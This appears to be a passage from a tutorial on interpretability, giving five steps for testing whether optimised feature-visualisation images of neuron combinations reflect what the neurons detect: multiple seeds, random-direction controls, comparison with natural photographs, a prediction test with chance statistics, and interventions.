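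### Checking an image of several neurons

The following procedure combines these tests. For a class logit, it is best to subtract the mean logit first to remove any term that all classes share.

1. **Use several seeds.** Optimise at least five images from different starting noise and record the activation of every neuron in a small combination, or the angle to the target for a whole layer. Only interpret patterns that recur and that don't depend on one neuron dominating the sum.
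2. **Add random directions.** Make images for several random directions with the same settings, and mix them with the others. Someone who doesn't know which is which should describe them all. If the random directions get equally clear descriptions, the clarity of the target's image is not evidence for its meaning.
3. **Compare with natural inputs.** Measure the target's activation on a large set of photographs and look at examples from the whole range, including low activations. Check how far the optimised image lies outside this range, since its activation can be several times that of a photograph, as with the brain-response model's face image.
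4. **Predict new activations.** Write down what the target seems to detect, then use this description to choose the more strongly activating photograph in each of 40 new pairs. Guessing gives about 20 correct answers, with a standard deviation of about 3, so 28 would be clearly better than chance. Repeat the test with a description based only on photographs to find out whether the optimised image adds anything.
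5. **Intervene.** Reduce and increase the target's activation on natural inputs in several steps, and record all the outputs, not just the expected one. Make changes of the same size along random directions and other learned directions. If the claim is that the network uses two neurons together, change each one alone and then both.
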